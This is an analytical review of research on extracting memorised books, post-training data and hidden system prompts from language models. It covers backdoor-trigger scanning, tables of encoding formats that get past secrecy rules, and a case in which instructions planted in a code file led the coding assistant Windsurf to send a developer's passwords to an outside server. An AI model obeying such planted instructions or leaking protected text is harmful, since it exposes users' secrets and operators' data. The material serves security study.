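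A low percentage of a long book can still be a substantial amount of copying. *A Game of Thrones* is nearly 300,000 words long, so Grok's 1.3 percent comes to about 3,700 words. The percentage is useful for judging whether a model holds a whole book, but someone worried about a leaked document would care about the number of words and what they contain.

Ahmed and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the models. They tested few books, used different settings for each service, and mostly reported the run that yielded the most text for each pairing of model and book. They didn't try respelling on Gemini or Grok, which might have produced more text with it. Commercial services also change over time, which makes exact replication difficult.

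The results are lower bounds on what the models have memorised. Most runs started from the beginning of a book, so an error in an early chapter could keep a run from reaching later passages that the model had also memorised. In an exploratory test, the researchers obtained the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby* through the ordinary ChatGPT website, which they could not do reliably through the developer interface. Leakage in everyday use could therefore be higher than in the main results, though a single informal test is weak evidence.

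### Estimating the risk for a single passage

A single run shows that a model can reproduce a text, but not how often it will. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues proposed a way to estimate this for open-weight models in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (March 2026). They give a model the beginning of a training passage in plain text and calculate the probability that it will continue with the rest.

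For an exact continuation the calculation is easy. If the prefix has a tokens and the target has T tokens, the probability is the product of the probabilities of the target's tokens:

p = Π Pr(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁), for t from a + 1 to a + T.

One pass through the model gives the probability of each token in the target given the text before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole target. In an example from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B has a 14.31 percent chance of producing the exact target, or about once in seven attempts. The most common test of memorisation would miss this because it generates only one continuation, always taking the most probable next token, and here that continuation differs slightly from the book.

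Near copies also matter to an author or to someone whose private details are in the text. Cooper and colleagues define near-verbatim risk as the total probability of all continuations within a chosen distance ε of the target:

p(ε) = Σ Pr(v | prefix), over every v with dist(v, target) ≤ ε.

Levenshtein distance, one of the distances used, counts the token substitutions, insertions and deletions needed to turn one text into another. In the Gatsby example, including two near copies along with the exact text raises the risk from 14.31 percent to at least 35.79 percent.

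The full sum is impossible to compute directly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a 50-token target, replacing at most two tokens already gives more than a trillion possible texts. Generating random samples and counting near copies also takes too long. If the true risk is 1 percent, a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one near copy requires about 300 samples. The researchers count a passage as extractable once its risk reaches 0.1 percent, and reliably estimating a risk that small takes about 100,000 samples.

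Their solution adapts beam search, a procedure that follows several continuations in parallel. At each step, the program extends every continuation with each token that can be sampled, typically the 40 most probable, and keeps the 20 most probable results. At the end, it adds up the probabilities of the continuations that are close enough to the target. This works because a model gives memorised text an unusually high probability, so near copies tend to be kept. The total can omit some near copies but counts nothing else, so it never exceeds the true risk that the model will produce one.

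The procedure takes about as much computation as generating 20 random samples. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby* with a risk of about 1 percent, it found 89.4 percent of the probability that the researchers had estimated from 10,000 samples, while 20 random samples found none of it.

Counting near copies raised the share of Wikipedia passages that counted as extractable from OLMo 2 32B, an open-weight model, from 1.42 to 2.57 percent. Some passages had no measured risk of exact copying but a near-verbatim risk above 85 percent. A model can thus recite a passage almost word for word on most attempts without an exact-match test ever detecting it, perhaps because the model always makes the same small change. Ko and colleagues used exact matches to compare extraction attacks, so they probably missed some leaks from both plain and strange prompts.

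The method needs the model's token probabilities, which commercial services mostly withhold, so it cannot convert the Harry Potter results into risk estimates for Claude or Gemini. Gemini's 76.8 percent is the share of the book recovered in one run, not the chance that someone who types in the novel's first sentence will receive the whole book.

### Plot summaries and fine-tuning

A later study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), recovered books from commercial models by fine-tuning them. The researchers trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, then gave them summaries of passages from 81 other books. The prompts were in ordinary English and quoted no passages from the books.

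Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o followed the plots in its own words and never copied more than 26 words in a row. Afterwards, all three models produced long passages from the books. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels was enough to extract text by more than 30 unrelated authors. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain, worked about as well in a test on *The Handmaid's Tale*, but machine-written stories had little effect. The researchers infer that fine-tuning on text the model has already memorised restores access to other memorised text.

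Their headline figure, up to 85 to 90 percent of a book, is not comparable with near-verbatim recall because it combines 100 replies for every summary and counts matches as short as five words, excluding phrases the summary supplied. In the tests across different authors, 76.6 percent of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6 percent were in runs of 50 or more. Comparisons with unrelated books showed that chance accounts for much less overlap than the researchers found, but short matches are still weak evidence that any particular passage was copied. The result for *Coraline* is much stronger evidence, because GPT-4o reproduced 68.9 percent of that book in runs of at least 50 words after fine-tuning.

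Liu and colleagues tested the effect of chat training directly by comparing the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 405B, both of which Meta publishes. The base model reproduced a great deal of book text and the chat model almost none. Fine-tuning the chat model on Murakami restored most of what the base model had produced. Chat training had hidden the text but left it in the weights, as it had in ChatGPT. Respelling and fine-tuning can both bring out text hidden this way.

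Liu and colleagues searched for the extracted passages in two web collections totaling more than eight trillion tokens. About 61 percent of the passages, and 90 percent of those longer than 150 words, had no exact match there. Yet 80 of the 81 books are in Books3 or LibGen, a large library of pirated books, so the models probably learned these passages from complete copies. Researchers trying to verify the leak against web pages alone would have missed most of the long passages.

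Of the three commercial models that were fine-tuned, only DeepSeek-V3.1 was newer than those Ahmed and colleagues tested. There seem to be no published attempts to extract books from models released in 2026, with either respelled or plain requests.

### Disclosure and the companies' responses

Ahmed and colleagues told all four companies about their findings. Only xAI, the developer of Grok, did not respond, according to *AI modeli i dalje na upit reproduciraju cijele zaštićene knjige*, a report by the Croatian technology publication Bug. The report does not describe the other companies' replies, and none of the four appears to have published a statement about the study.

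Google told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that a model contains no copy of its training data, and OpenAI made a similar claim, according to Futurism's *Researchers Just Found Something That Could Shake the AI Industry*. These claims are hard to reconcile with a model that can write out most of a novel from its opening lines, even though a model contains no text files. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect US courts to treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. Under that test, it could matter whether a plain request extracts the book or an attacker needs thousands of respelled ones.

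## Chat markers and rare tokens that reveal what a model was trained on

Extraction attacks that target books and web pages mostly recover text from the first and longest stage of training. In a later stage, called post-training, developers train the model on much smaller sets of questions, answers and worked solutions. They often keep these sets private even when they publish the model's weights, because good examples are expensive to produce and competitors could use them.

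The special tokens of a chat template can make a model generate text that closely resembles these private examples, and sometimes copies them. Rare tokens in a model's vocabulary reveal less. They can suggest whether a phrase was in the training data, but they don't make the model reproduce the documents that contained it.

### Prompting a model with an empty user turn

Chat markers usually appear only in post-training data. A model given only the marker for a user's turn will predict what a user might write, and nearly everything it has learned about text in that position comes from its post-training examples.

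Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, used this to generate training data. They gave Meta's Llama 3 chat models only the markers that open a user's turn, let the model write a question, then added the rest of the template and let it answer. This produced four million question-answer pairs. A Llama 3 8B base model trained on such data performed about as well on some tests as Meta's own chat version, which was trained on more than ten million examples.

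The method worked even when post-training did not directly train the model to predict the questions. Developers often use the loss −log P(A | Q), which trains the model only to predict the answer A given the question Q. Xu and colleagues guessed that models still retain some memory of the distribution of questions, but left the matter to future research.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied that question in *Extracting alignment data in open models*. They chose OLMo 2 13B, from the Allen Institute for AI, because its post-training data is public. They prompted it with the marker that starts a document and the marker that opens a user's turn, and collected one million outputs. For each output, they searched for the closest match among the 939,000 examples the institute had used for supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns to imitate sample answers.

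They compared texts by meaning, using a text embedding. This is a list of numbers that a separate model computes for a passage, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The score of an output g is

s(g) = maxᵢ e(g) · e(tᵢ),

where e gives the embedding of a text, scaled to length one, and tᵢ runs over the training examples. Identical texts score 1. After reading samples at different scores, the researchers set a threshold of 0.95 and called everything above it approximate semantic memorisation.

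### An arithmetic question and the tenfold claim

One output asks for the value of y in 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432 = y and offers five answer options. Because 432 is 12 × 6², the left side simplifies to 12² × 6², which is 72², or 5,184. The closest training example has the same question, steps and correct option, but the four wrong options and a few linking words are different.

The embedding score for this pair is 0.986. Barbero and colleagues also calculated an edit similarity,

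1 − Levenshtein(A, B) / max(|A|, |B|),

where |A| and |B| are the lengths of the two texts. This came to 0.699, which means that the necessary edits amount to about 30 percent of the longer text. Google's Gemini 2.5 report counted text as approximately memorised above 0.9, so by that standard the arithmetic question would not count. Near-verbatim recall, the measure for whole books, wouldn't help either, because it ignores matches this short.

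The strongest sign of copying in this pair is that both texts contain the same formatting errors, which neither score measures separately. The worked solution in the training example has lost its formatting, so 6⁴ appears as 64 and the denominators of the fractions have moved to the end. The model's output has the same errors, with one digit changed. A model that had only learned how to write arithmetic questions would be unlikely to reproduce them.

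Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching undercounts memorisation by at least a factor of ten. Very few of the 100,000 outputs they scored by edit similarity reached 0.9, while a much larger share of the million they scored by embedding similarity reached 0.95. They show both results as histograms without exact counts. The ratio also depends on the two thresholds, and it shows an undercount only if the embedding matches are memorised text. A summary of *Extracting alignment data in open models* for the machine learning conference ICML claims that models leak at least ten times more training data than people believed, which is too broad a conclusion to draw from two ways of scoring one model's output.

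### Whether closeness proves copying

A model can also write something close to a training example because it has learned what such examples are like. This could explain some of the matches that Barbero and colleagues print, but others are hard to explain this way.

| Subject of the output | Main differences from the closest training example | Embedding score |
|---|---|---|
| Sale price of saris after two discounts | Most of the answer options, and a wrong final answer | 0.98 |
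| Size of a loan that cost 5,400 rupees in interest | No answer options and no working | 0.97 |
| Emily's height after a year of growth | 54 inches instead of 55, a brother instead of a sister | 0.95 |
| Number of people who shared a pizza | 16 slices instead of 24, and different wording | 0.94 |
| Cost of a week's car rental | A different story with the same daily rate | 0.90 |

The sari question repeats an ungrammatical sentence from the training example almost word for word, so the model almost certainly memorised it. The match scored highly even though the training example gives the correct price of 342 rupees and the model's working ends at 324, which shows that the embedding responds little to errors. It is less clear whether the model memorised the question about Emily. Barbero and colleagues observed that examples were more likely to count as memorised if post-training contained several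 versions of the same problem, or if earlier training contained similar ones. A model could then produce a close match by recombining many similar exercises without having stored any one of them.

The score also depends on the size of the collection. It uses the best match among 939,000 examples, many of which resemble each other, so even a newly written school exercise might closely match one of them.

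The experiment's one baseline measures the effect of the chat marker. In 1,000 outputs for each prompt, the average best score was 0.857 with only the document marker and 0.892 with the user marker added, so the user marker moves the output toward the post-training data. But both averages are well below 0.95, and we can't infer from the higher average how many more examples the model copied.

A better control would compare the model's outputs with held-out examples, which come from the same source but weren't used in training. If the outputs are as close to the held-out examples as to the training examples, that closeness isn't evidence of memorisation. Barbero and colleagues had no held-out set, but because OLMo's data is public, someone could create one by repeating the post-training on a random half of the examples and holding out the other half.

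Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, show how much this control can matter, although they worked with image generators. Their test pools the training and held-out images and calculates a statistic S, such as the share of generated images whose nearest neighbour comes from the training set. It then reassigns the labels "training" and "held-out" at random B times. The p-value is

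p = (1 + number of reassignments with a statistic at least as large as S) / (1 + B).

If the model does not favor the images it trained on, the real labels should look like a random assignment, and p will usually be large.

They applied several tests to 24 generators that copied essentially nothing. An established test for copying, which doesn't reassign labels, flagged ten. The nearest-neighbour statistic still flagged seven with reassignment, because a model's output can be biased toward its training images without reproducing any. A count restricted to near-duplicates flagged none. In a simulation, the established test also flagged a model that had no access to the training set. That model generated only typical samples, which lie close to all real data. The reassignment test correctly detected no copying (p = 0.91).

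These error rates come from images and can't be applied to OLMo. The same mistake is possible with text, though, because typical examples get higher embedding scores. To address this problem in language models, *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) in one experiment compares the target model with one trained on near-duplicates of a sequence but no exact copies, and counts only the difference between the two models as memorisation. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) instead uses sequences from a known grammar, which sets a limit on how well a model can predict new sequences even if it knows the rules perfectly. A model that predicts familiar sequences better than this limit must have learned which ones were in its training data.

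Barbero and colleagues have good evidence that OLMo 2 reproduces some of its post-training examples, but no reliable estimate of how many. The term "semantic memorisation" is misleading because the matches it describes may only reflect a familiar type of exercise.

### Questions from reinforcement learning

The researchers found clearer cases of copying in Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, a model trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to solve problems and training makes successful attempts more likely. From 100,000 outputs, they recovered a number of training questions word for word. In one case, the model wrote out the exact text of a question about the quotient of two polynomials, then its own solution, then the correct answer.

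The opening of this model's template is mostly plain English instructions, so it evidently doesn't need an unusual special token. It only has to be text the model has learned to associate with post-training examples.

This copying is surprising because reinforcement learning rewards the model for its attempts at answering questions, not for predicting the questions themselves. The researchers compared the probability of 142,770 training questions before and after reinforcement learning and found that many had become more likely. Some rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. If these probabilities hold for the prompt used in the attack, such a question would appear about once in 100,000 outputs instead of once in 100 billion. However, the comparison didn't include similar questions that were not used in training, so part of the increase may come from the model assigning a higher probability to mathematics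 problems in general.

Barbero and colleagues offer a tentative explanation of how a model could learn questions that training does not reward it for predicting. One step of training on the answer changes the weights θ by η∇log P(A | Q), where η is the step size and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. To a first approximation, this changes the log-probability of the question by

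η ∇log P(A | Q) · ∇log P(Q).

If the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, the product is positive and the question becomes more likely as a side effect. This shows that the effect is possible, but the researchers did not measure whether it is large enough to explain the copied questions, some of which may have been in earlier training data.

### Training a new model on the output

Barbero and colleagues also tested whether the output is useful as training data. They filtered about 930,000 generated examples with Gemini 2.5 and used them to train OLMo 2 7B, then trained another copy on the original examples for comparison. The model trained on generated examples scored higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (78.5 against 73.8 percent), but lower on the harder MATH problems (17.1 against 20.8 percent). It scored much lower on a test of following precise instructions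 (50.3 against 66.2 percent). On the other five benchmarks, it scored higher or trailed by a smaller margin.

In a similar test, reinforcement learning on 57,000 generated problems recovered most of the performance that the original problems gave. This is a commercial risk for a developer whose advantage lies in its post-training data, whether or not the model copied the examples.

Training a good model on generated questions is weak evidence that the questions were memorised, because a new, well-written problem can teach a model as much as a memorised one. Xu and colleagues had already trained good models on generated questions without knowing whether any were copies. Gemini's filtering may also have improved the generated set.

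### Why the attack needs control of the tokens

The prompt has to end right after the marker that opens the user's turn. Someone running an open-weight model can do this because they control exactly which tokens the model receives. A hosted chat service normally adds the markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's, so the model writes an answer instead of a question.

Typing an imitation marker doesn't fully recreate the conditions. Even if the service converted it into a real special token, the server would still add its own markers afterwards. Special tokens have also crashed inference servers, which gives services another reason to block such text. Barbero and colleagues tested only open models. They say an attack on a closed model would have to imitate the tokens' effect, which they consider harder but not necessarily impossible. Yang and colleagues' experiments with forged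 turns showed that imitations can make models follow planted instructions, but this doesn't show that they can make models recite post-training data.

Defenders can also use chat markers to find backdoored models, which an attacker has trained to misbehave when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner for such models. Microsoft explains that special tokens from the chat template can lead a backdoored model to emit fragments of the data that planted the backdoor, including the trigger. A recovered trigger is better evidence than a high similarity score because a tester can easily verify it by entering it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

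The method can fail if the trigger is a general topic or tone. In a test reported in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs generated without a question was related to the planted behaviour, and that output would not have activated it.

### How glitch tokens arise

Some ordinary-looking strings make a model behave strangely because they correspond to tokens that almost never appeared in its training data. A model asked to repeat one may produce an unrelated word or nonsense. Researchers call these tokens glitch tokens or under-trained tokens. The most famous is "SolidGoldMagikarp".

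Rare tokens arise because developers build the tokeniser separately from the model, often from a smaller collection of text. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with small units and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. A string that is common in the tokeniser's data can get its own token even if it is rare or absent in the model's training data. Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* discusses a token that GPT-4 misread, probably derived from the name of a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in a forum devoted to counting.

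Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found under-trained tokens in every model they tested, typically 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary. The number seems to depend heavily on how closely the data used to build the tokeniser matches the data used to train the model. GPT-NeoX 20B, which was developed with the same data for both, had only 10 confirmed cases among its 993 most suspicious tokens. A version of OLMo with the same tokeniser but different training data had more than 170.

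To find such tokens, Land and Bartolo look at the rows of numbers by which a model represents each token, known as token embeddings. Many developers use weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights toward zero unless training keeps adjusting them, so an input embedding close to zero suggests a token that seldom appeared. Some models use the same numbers for input and output. For these, the researchers take the average direction u of tokens known to be unused and measure how far each embedding e is from it:

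1 − (e · u) / (|e| |u|).

A small distance makes a token suspect. The researchers then ask the model to repeat the most suspicious 2 percent of tokens, and they confirm a token if the model always gives it a probability below 1 percent. On OLMo, whose training data is public, the measures closely followed how often each token had appeared in that data. Checking the top 2 percent found 175 tokens, while checking the entire vocabulary found 191.

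Outsiders can't inspect the embeddings of closed models, but they can test strings that fail in related open ones. Mistral's "medium" model failed to repeat strings that are under-trained in Llama 2. This fits other evidence, from a leaked early version, that Mistral derived the model from Llama 2 70B. The test gives a clue to which model Mistral started from, but it doesn't recover any training text.

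Researchers can sometimes trace a token to a particular document. The developers of StarCoder2, an open coding model, published their tokeniser's training data, and Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens to one file that repeats dummy text to illustrate variable names in Java. Other tokens, in Swiss German, came from a list of solutions to a word game. Land and Bartolo could identify these files only because the data was public. The tokens contain a few words at most, and an under-trained token suggests that the model saw little or nothing of the document it came from.

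### What the gpt-oss vocabulary suggests

OpenAI's gpt-oss models let researchers study the vocabulary of its closed models. According to OpenAI's model card, the gpt-oss tokeniser extends the one used for GPT-4o and has 201,088 tokens. The card describes the training data only as trillions of tokens of text with an emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge.

In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) examined the length of each token's embedding. About 936 tokens had very short embeddings and had probably never appeared in training. Most were reserved special tokens or bytes that normal text never contains. Among the tokens outside the basic English character set, many with the longest embeddings were Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites. Land and Bartolo had already noticed tokens from Chinese advertisements in GPT-4o's vocabulary. Such tokens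 only show what was in the tokeniser's data, so Finke then tested whether the models recognised them.

Finke took the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings and asked GPT-5 and gpt-oss models four times to translate each one and name its language. A model receives each token as one number, not as separate characters, so it can't work out the meaning of one it has never seen. All the OpenAI models recognised one of the explicit phrases at least some of the time, but they failed on many others. Finke concludes that the recognised phrases were in the training data and calls the evidence strong.

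The inference is reasonable for phrases that a model repeatedly translates correctly. It is weaker for one success in four attempts, because a model might guess that an unfamiliar token is Chinese and belongs to a common type of spam. Claude 4, which Finke used for comparison, always answered correctly, so the phrases can be translated, but this doesn't establish how often an OpenAI model would guess right about a token it had never seen. Testing the model on tokens known to be absent from its training data would have measured that.

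One reader objected that an embedding's length depends on many factors and on training details that OpenAI may not have disclosed. The objection applies more to the claim about the 936 short embeddings than to the translation test, which used length only to choose candidates.

Finke also tried to identify the source. Phrases with more search results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, tended to get more correct answers (a rank correlation of 0.448, where 1 would be perfect agreement). He calls this weak evidence that OpenAI trained on text from GitHub, since a phrase common there may be common elsewhere too. Some of the matching GitHub pages were spam, and others were lists of words for moderators to block. A model could therefore have learned an adult website's phrase from one of these pages, even if OpenAI never collected the website itself.

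Finke's test recovered no documents. He took each phrase from a public vocabulary and got back a translation, whereas Barbero and colleagues obtained complete questions that they had not put into the prompt. At best, Finke's method can show whether a known phrase was in the training data.

Finke recommends that developers keep uncommon strings out of their vocabularies. For models already in use, *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes splitting the affected text into different tokens without changing the weights. A service that did this would make Finke's test much less informative, because the model could read the phrase from its parts even if it had never been trained on the original token.

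## Encoded requests for hidden system instructions

A system prompt is easier to extract than training data because the service sends it to the model with every user's message, so the model only has to copy it. To extract training data, an attacker has to make the model reproduce text from its weights.

A system prompt reveals only what the operator wrote in it, not training data or the server's internals. That text can still include information an attacker wants, such as tool names, the routes the application uses to fetch data, or a password the operator should have stored elsewhere.

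Many operators tell the model to keep its instructions secret. Models that refuse a direct request for the instructions often provide them when a user asks for a translation, a version in cipher or a settings file. The model apparently treats this request as a conversion task rather than as disclosure, even though the converted text reveals just as much.

### Early attacks by translation

Without a secrecy rule, plain requests are usually enough. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, gave 11 models prompts that the researchers already knew and sent up to 105 plain requests for each one. They counted a prompt p as leaked if their best guess g contained at least 90 percent of its tokens in the right order:

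|LCS(p, g)| / |p| ≥ 0.9,

where LCS is the longest common subsequence, the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order. The models leaked between 68 and 95 percent of their prompts on average, and GPT-4 leaked 86 percent. Extracting one prompt from GPT-4 cost less than a dollar.

A real attacker can't compare an extracted system prompt with the original, but can check whether several extractions agree. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to judge extractions by this agreement. Its confident judgements were right more than 90 percent of the time for most of the models they attacked.

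Zhang and colleagues then tested commercial chatbots. Microsoft had instructed Bing Chat not to discuss its prompt, and a request for it in English failed. The same request in Japanese produced the prompt in Japanese. The researchers think a filter on Bing's output was blocking the original English wording. They had no official text to check this result against, but Anthropic's prompt for Claude 3 Sonnet was public. The prompt they extracted from Claude closely matched the public version, apart from three missing sentences and one extra. Extractions through other languages had the same differences, so Anthropic had probably edited the prompt in the meantime.

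To study such filters, the researchers built one that returned nothing if an answer shared five consecutive words with the prompt. It completely stopped the plain attack on the three models they tried. They then asked other models to put a symbol between the words of the answer or write it in a simple letter-shifting cipher. Llama-2-chat-70B leaked 68 to 80 percent of its prompts this way, while the much smaller Alpaca-7B leaked almost none. Nearly all the successful attacks used the symbols, because none of the models could apply the cipher properly.

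### Thirteen formats compared

In April 2026, a group of researchers published a detailed comparison of such formats. They tested seven models from four families with 46 system instructions that the models were supposed to protect. The example they print contains an invented key and tells the model never to reveal, repeat or refer to it. The attacks asked for the protected text as an encoding or formatting task. The success rate is the share of the 46 instructions that the model disclosed. The researchers had the original instructions, so they could check the output against them.

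The table gives success rates in percent for four of the models. The first number in each pair is for the original instructions, and the second is for versions the researchers rewrote to resist these attacks.

| Format | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-3.5-turbo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAML | 96 → 63 | 85 → 35 | 61 → 4 | 89 → 54 |
| TOML | 91 → 41 | 87 → 28 | 63 → 7 | 87 → 61 |
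| .gitignore file | 91 → 28 | 72 → 28 | 54 → 4 | 83 → 63 |
| Cron comment | 78 → 17 | 63 → 17 | 46 → 13 | 61 → 54 |
| JSON | 24 → 4 | 59 → 11 | 37 → 7 | 67 → 57 |
| Syslog | 15 → 21 | 7 → 4 | 20 → 2 | 63 → 54 |
| HTTP header | 13 → 2 | 13 → 0 | 20 → 0 | 33 → 20 |
| Leetspeak | 35 → 7 | 20 → 11 | 13 → 0 | 61 → 65 |
| ROT13 | 30 → 4 | 4 → 4 | 17 → 0 | 24 → 26 |
| Pig Latin | 9 → 0 | 59 → 24 | 9 → 0 | 43 → 48 |
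| Emoji | 9 → 2 | 13 → 4 | 2 → 0 | 20 → 9 |
| Morse code | 7 → 2 | 20 → 0 | 9 → 0 | 15 → 13 |
| Base64 | 9 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 4 → 2 | 9 → 4 |

The first seven formats are common in computing. Programmers use YAML, TOML and JSON for settings and structured data. A .gitignore file lists files that a version-control program should skip, and cron comments are notes in a schedule of automatic tasks. Syslog is a format for server logs, and HTTP headers accompany web requests. The other six change the characters in the text. For example, leetspeak replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols, ROT13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and Base64 rewrites data with 64 characters.

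The strangest-looking formats were mostly the least effective. YAML extracted between 61 and 96 percent of the original instructions, while Base64 never extracted more than 9 percent, and Morse code and emoji never more than 20 percent. The researchers' rate for the group of formats that includes YAML and TOML was 98 percent on GPT-4.1-mini, 96 percent on GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 3 8B, and 74 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The group rates are higher than those of the individual formats, presumably because an instruction counted as leaked if any format in the group worked.

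The pattern has exceptions. JSON is as ordinary as YAML but did much worse on GPT-4.1-mini, and HTTP headers did poorly on every model, so a familiar format doesn't guarantee success. Leetspeak worked 61 percent of the time on Llama 3 8B, and Pig Latin worked 59 percent of the time on GPT-3.5-turbo.

Base64 and Morse code may have failed because the models recognised an attack, or because they couldn't do the conversion. Writing Base64 requires a model to recode every character correctly, while YAML can leave the words of a sentence unchanged. Zhang and colleagues had seen their models fail at a much simpler cipher. They also expected more capable models to be able to leak a prompt in more ways, since those models can do more kinds of conversion. The four models in the table are older than the leading models of 2026, which may well produce more accurate Base64.

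Which format works best for an attacker also depends on the defence. This comparison tested whether a model would obey its secrecy rule. A filter that searches for the prompt's wording could still catch a YAML answer, which keeps the words intact, but would miss the same text in Base64. Encoding may therefore help an attacker more against a filter than against the model's refusal.

A request for output in YAML, a common file format, can be a readable sentence, with only the answer in an altered form. The highest leakage rates in the study are therefore evidence of a gap in an operator's rule, and they provide little evidence about how well obfuscated prompts work.

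### Why models ignore the secrecy rule

The idea that models mistake disclosure for harmless formatting fits these results, but success rates alone can't confirm it. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, looked for a cause inside three open models. They combined 10 system prompts, 100 secrecy rules and 200 attack prompts into 200,000 test cases for each model, and measured how the model divided its attention between the rule and the attack:

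DAR = A_def / (A_def + A_adv),

where A_def is the average attention that the answer gives to each token of the rule, and A_adv is the average for each token of the attack. Successful attacks tended to have a lower ratio than failed ones, and the difference was already present at the first token of the answer.

The researchers call this attention drift and regard it as a root cause of leaks. The measurement doesn't establish that attention drift causes leaks, because a model might attend more to a request when it is already about to comply. They also trained a defence that raises attention to the rule, and it greatly reduced leakage. But the same training directly rewarded the model for refusing attacks, so the result doesn't show how much the change in attention contributed.

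### Rewriting the instructions

The April study tried the simpler remedy of stating the secrecy rule more carefully. A reasoning model rewrote each system instruction once, before deployment. The new version forbade partial disclosure and any hint that would let a user reconstruct the secret. It also required the application's model to refuse requests to transform or encode the protected text, and to put secrecy ahead of the user's formatting instructions.

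Rewriting worked best on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where no format succeeded more than 13 percent of the time afterwards. The two OpenAI models also leaked much less, but GPT-4.1-mini still disclosed 63 percent of its instructions in YAML. Anyone who can try several formats would probably still get most of that model's instructions.

The result for Llama 3 8B was much weaker. Success with TOML fell only from 87 to 61 percent, and with .gitignore files from 83 to 63 percent. The rate for formats that alter individual letters stayed at 78 percent. Leetspeak, ROT13 and Pig Latin each succeeded slightly more often than before, but with 46 instructions these increases amount to one or two extra leaks and could easily be chance. A model of this size may be worse at following a long list of rules.

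A strict rule could also make an application less useful, for example if it blocks ordinary requests to convert a document. Yang, Zeng and colleagues measured this kind of trade-off for other defences. They had a language model score leakage from 1 to 10 (worst) and the quality of answers to normal questions from 1 to 10 (best). The table shows the range across their three open models.

| Defence | Leakage score | Answer quality |
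|---|---|---|
| Secrecy rule alone | 4.7–6.1 | 6.6–7.6 |
| System prompt replaced by learned numbers (SysVec) | 1.1–2.0 | 4.0–4.4 |
| Secrecy rule plus a short trained input (AREA) | 1.4–2.1 | 6.3–7.1 |

AREA, the method the paper proposes, keeps the system prompt's text and adds a sequence of trained numbers after the rule. It gave the best balance, but an operator has to train it separately for each system prompt. An attacker who could try many variations and pick them by their similarity to the real prompt still obtained paraphrases of it.

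The researchers also tested four disguises designed to defeat AREA. On a system with no defence, requests for encoded output had the lowest leakage score of the four, 6.1, while requests whose meaning competed with the secrecy rule had the highest, 7.5. This again suggests that encoding is not an especially effective way to make a model disclose its instructions.

### Leaks from applications in use

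To find out how common leaks are, Yang, Zeng and colleagues attacked 1,200 public applications, 200 on each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and ByteDance's Coze. They used attack prompts from public collections and sent each one ten times. In all, 1,064 applications leaked their system prompts, with rates between 81 and 93.5 percent on each platform. These rates combine all the attack prompts, so they don't show how much encoding contributed.

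Where they could, the researchers asked an application's developer to confirm the leaked text. Otherwise, they required at least seven of the ten answers to have consistent content and two reviewers to agree. A few of these cases may still be false, but Zhang and colleagues got high precision from a similar check, which suggests that such errors are rare.

About 52 percent of the leaking applications had a rule against disclosure. This doesn't measure the effect of such rules, because they might have been more common among the 136 applications that did not leak. It does set a limit, though. Even if all 136 had a rule, the leakage rate among applications with a rule would still be

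0.52 × 1,064 / (0.52 × 1,064 + 136) ≈ 80 percent.

At most, then, one application in five with such a rule resisted.

All the leaked prompts described how their applications work, which could help a competitor copy them. More sensitive material was much rarer. Tool and workflow details appeared in 5.1 percent of the leaked prompts, private documents in 4.7 percent, and the developer's personal details in 2.9 percent. Access secrets, such as passwords and private web addresses for other software, appeared in 1.6 percent, or about 17 applications.

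A leaked access key can be misused even if the system has no other flaw. One popular travel planner had a key for the mapping service Amap in its prompt, and anyone who obtained it could have used the service at the developer's expense. The developer cancelled the key after Yang, Zeng and colleagues reported the leak. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, part of a widely used list of security risks, advises developers to keep credentials out of system prompts and not to treat the prompt as a secret or a security control.

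All six platforms acknowledged the reports. Alibaba and Baidu classified the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities, while OpenAI says in its public policy that model safety issues don't suit a bug bounty programme because developers can't fix them one by one.

### Windsurf and EmailGPT

Yang, Zeng and colleagues cite two other cases as evidence that leaked prompts lead to more serious attacks. According to the original reports, the leak played a smaller role in both cases than this suggests.

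Windsurf is a program that helps developers write code. According to Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf*, a security researcher read its system prompt to find out which tools the assistant could use, and found one that opened web pages without the developer's approval. The researcher then planted instructions in a source code file. When a developer asked Windsurf to analyse that file, the assistant read passwords and other settings from the developer's computer and sent them to an outside server in a web request.

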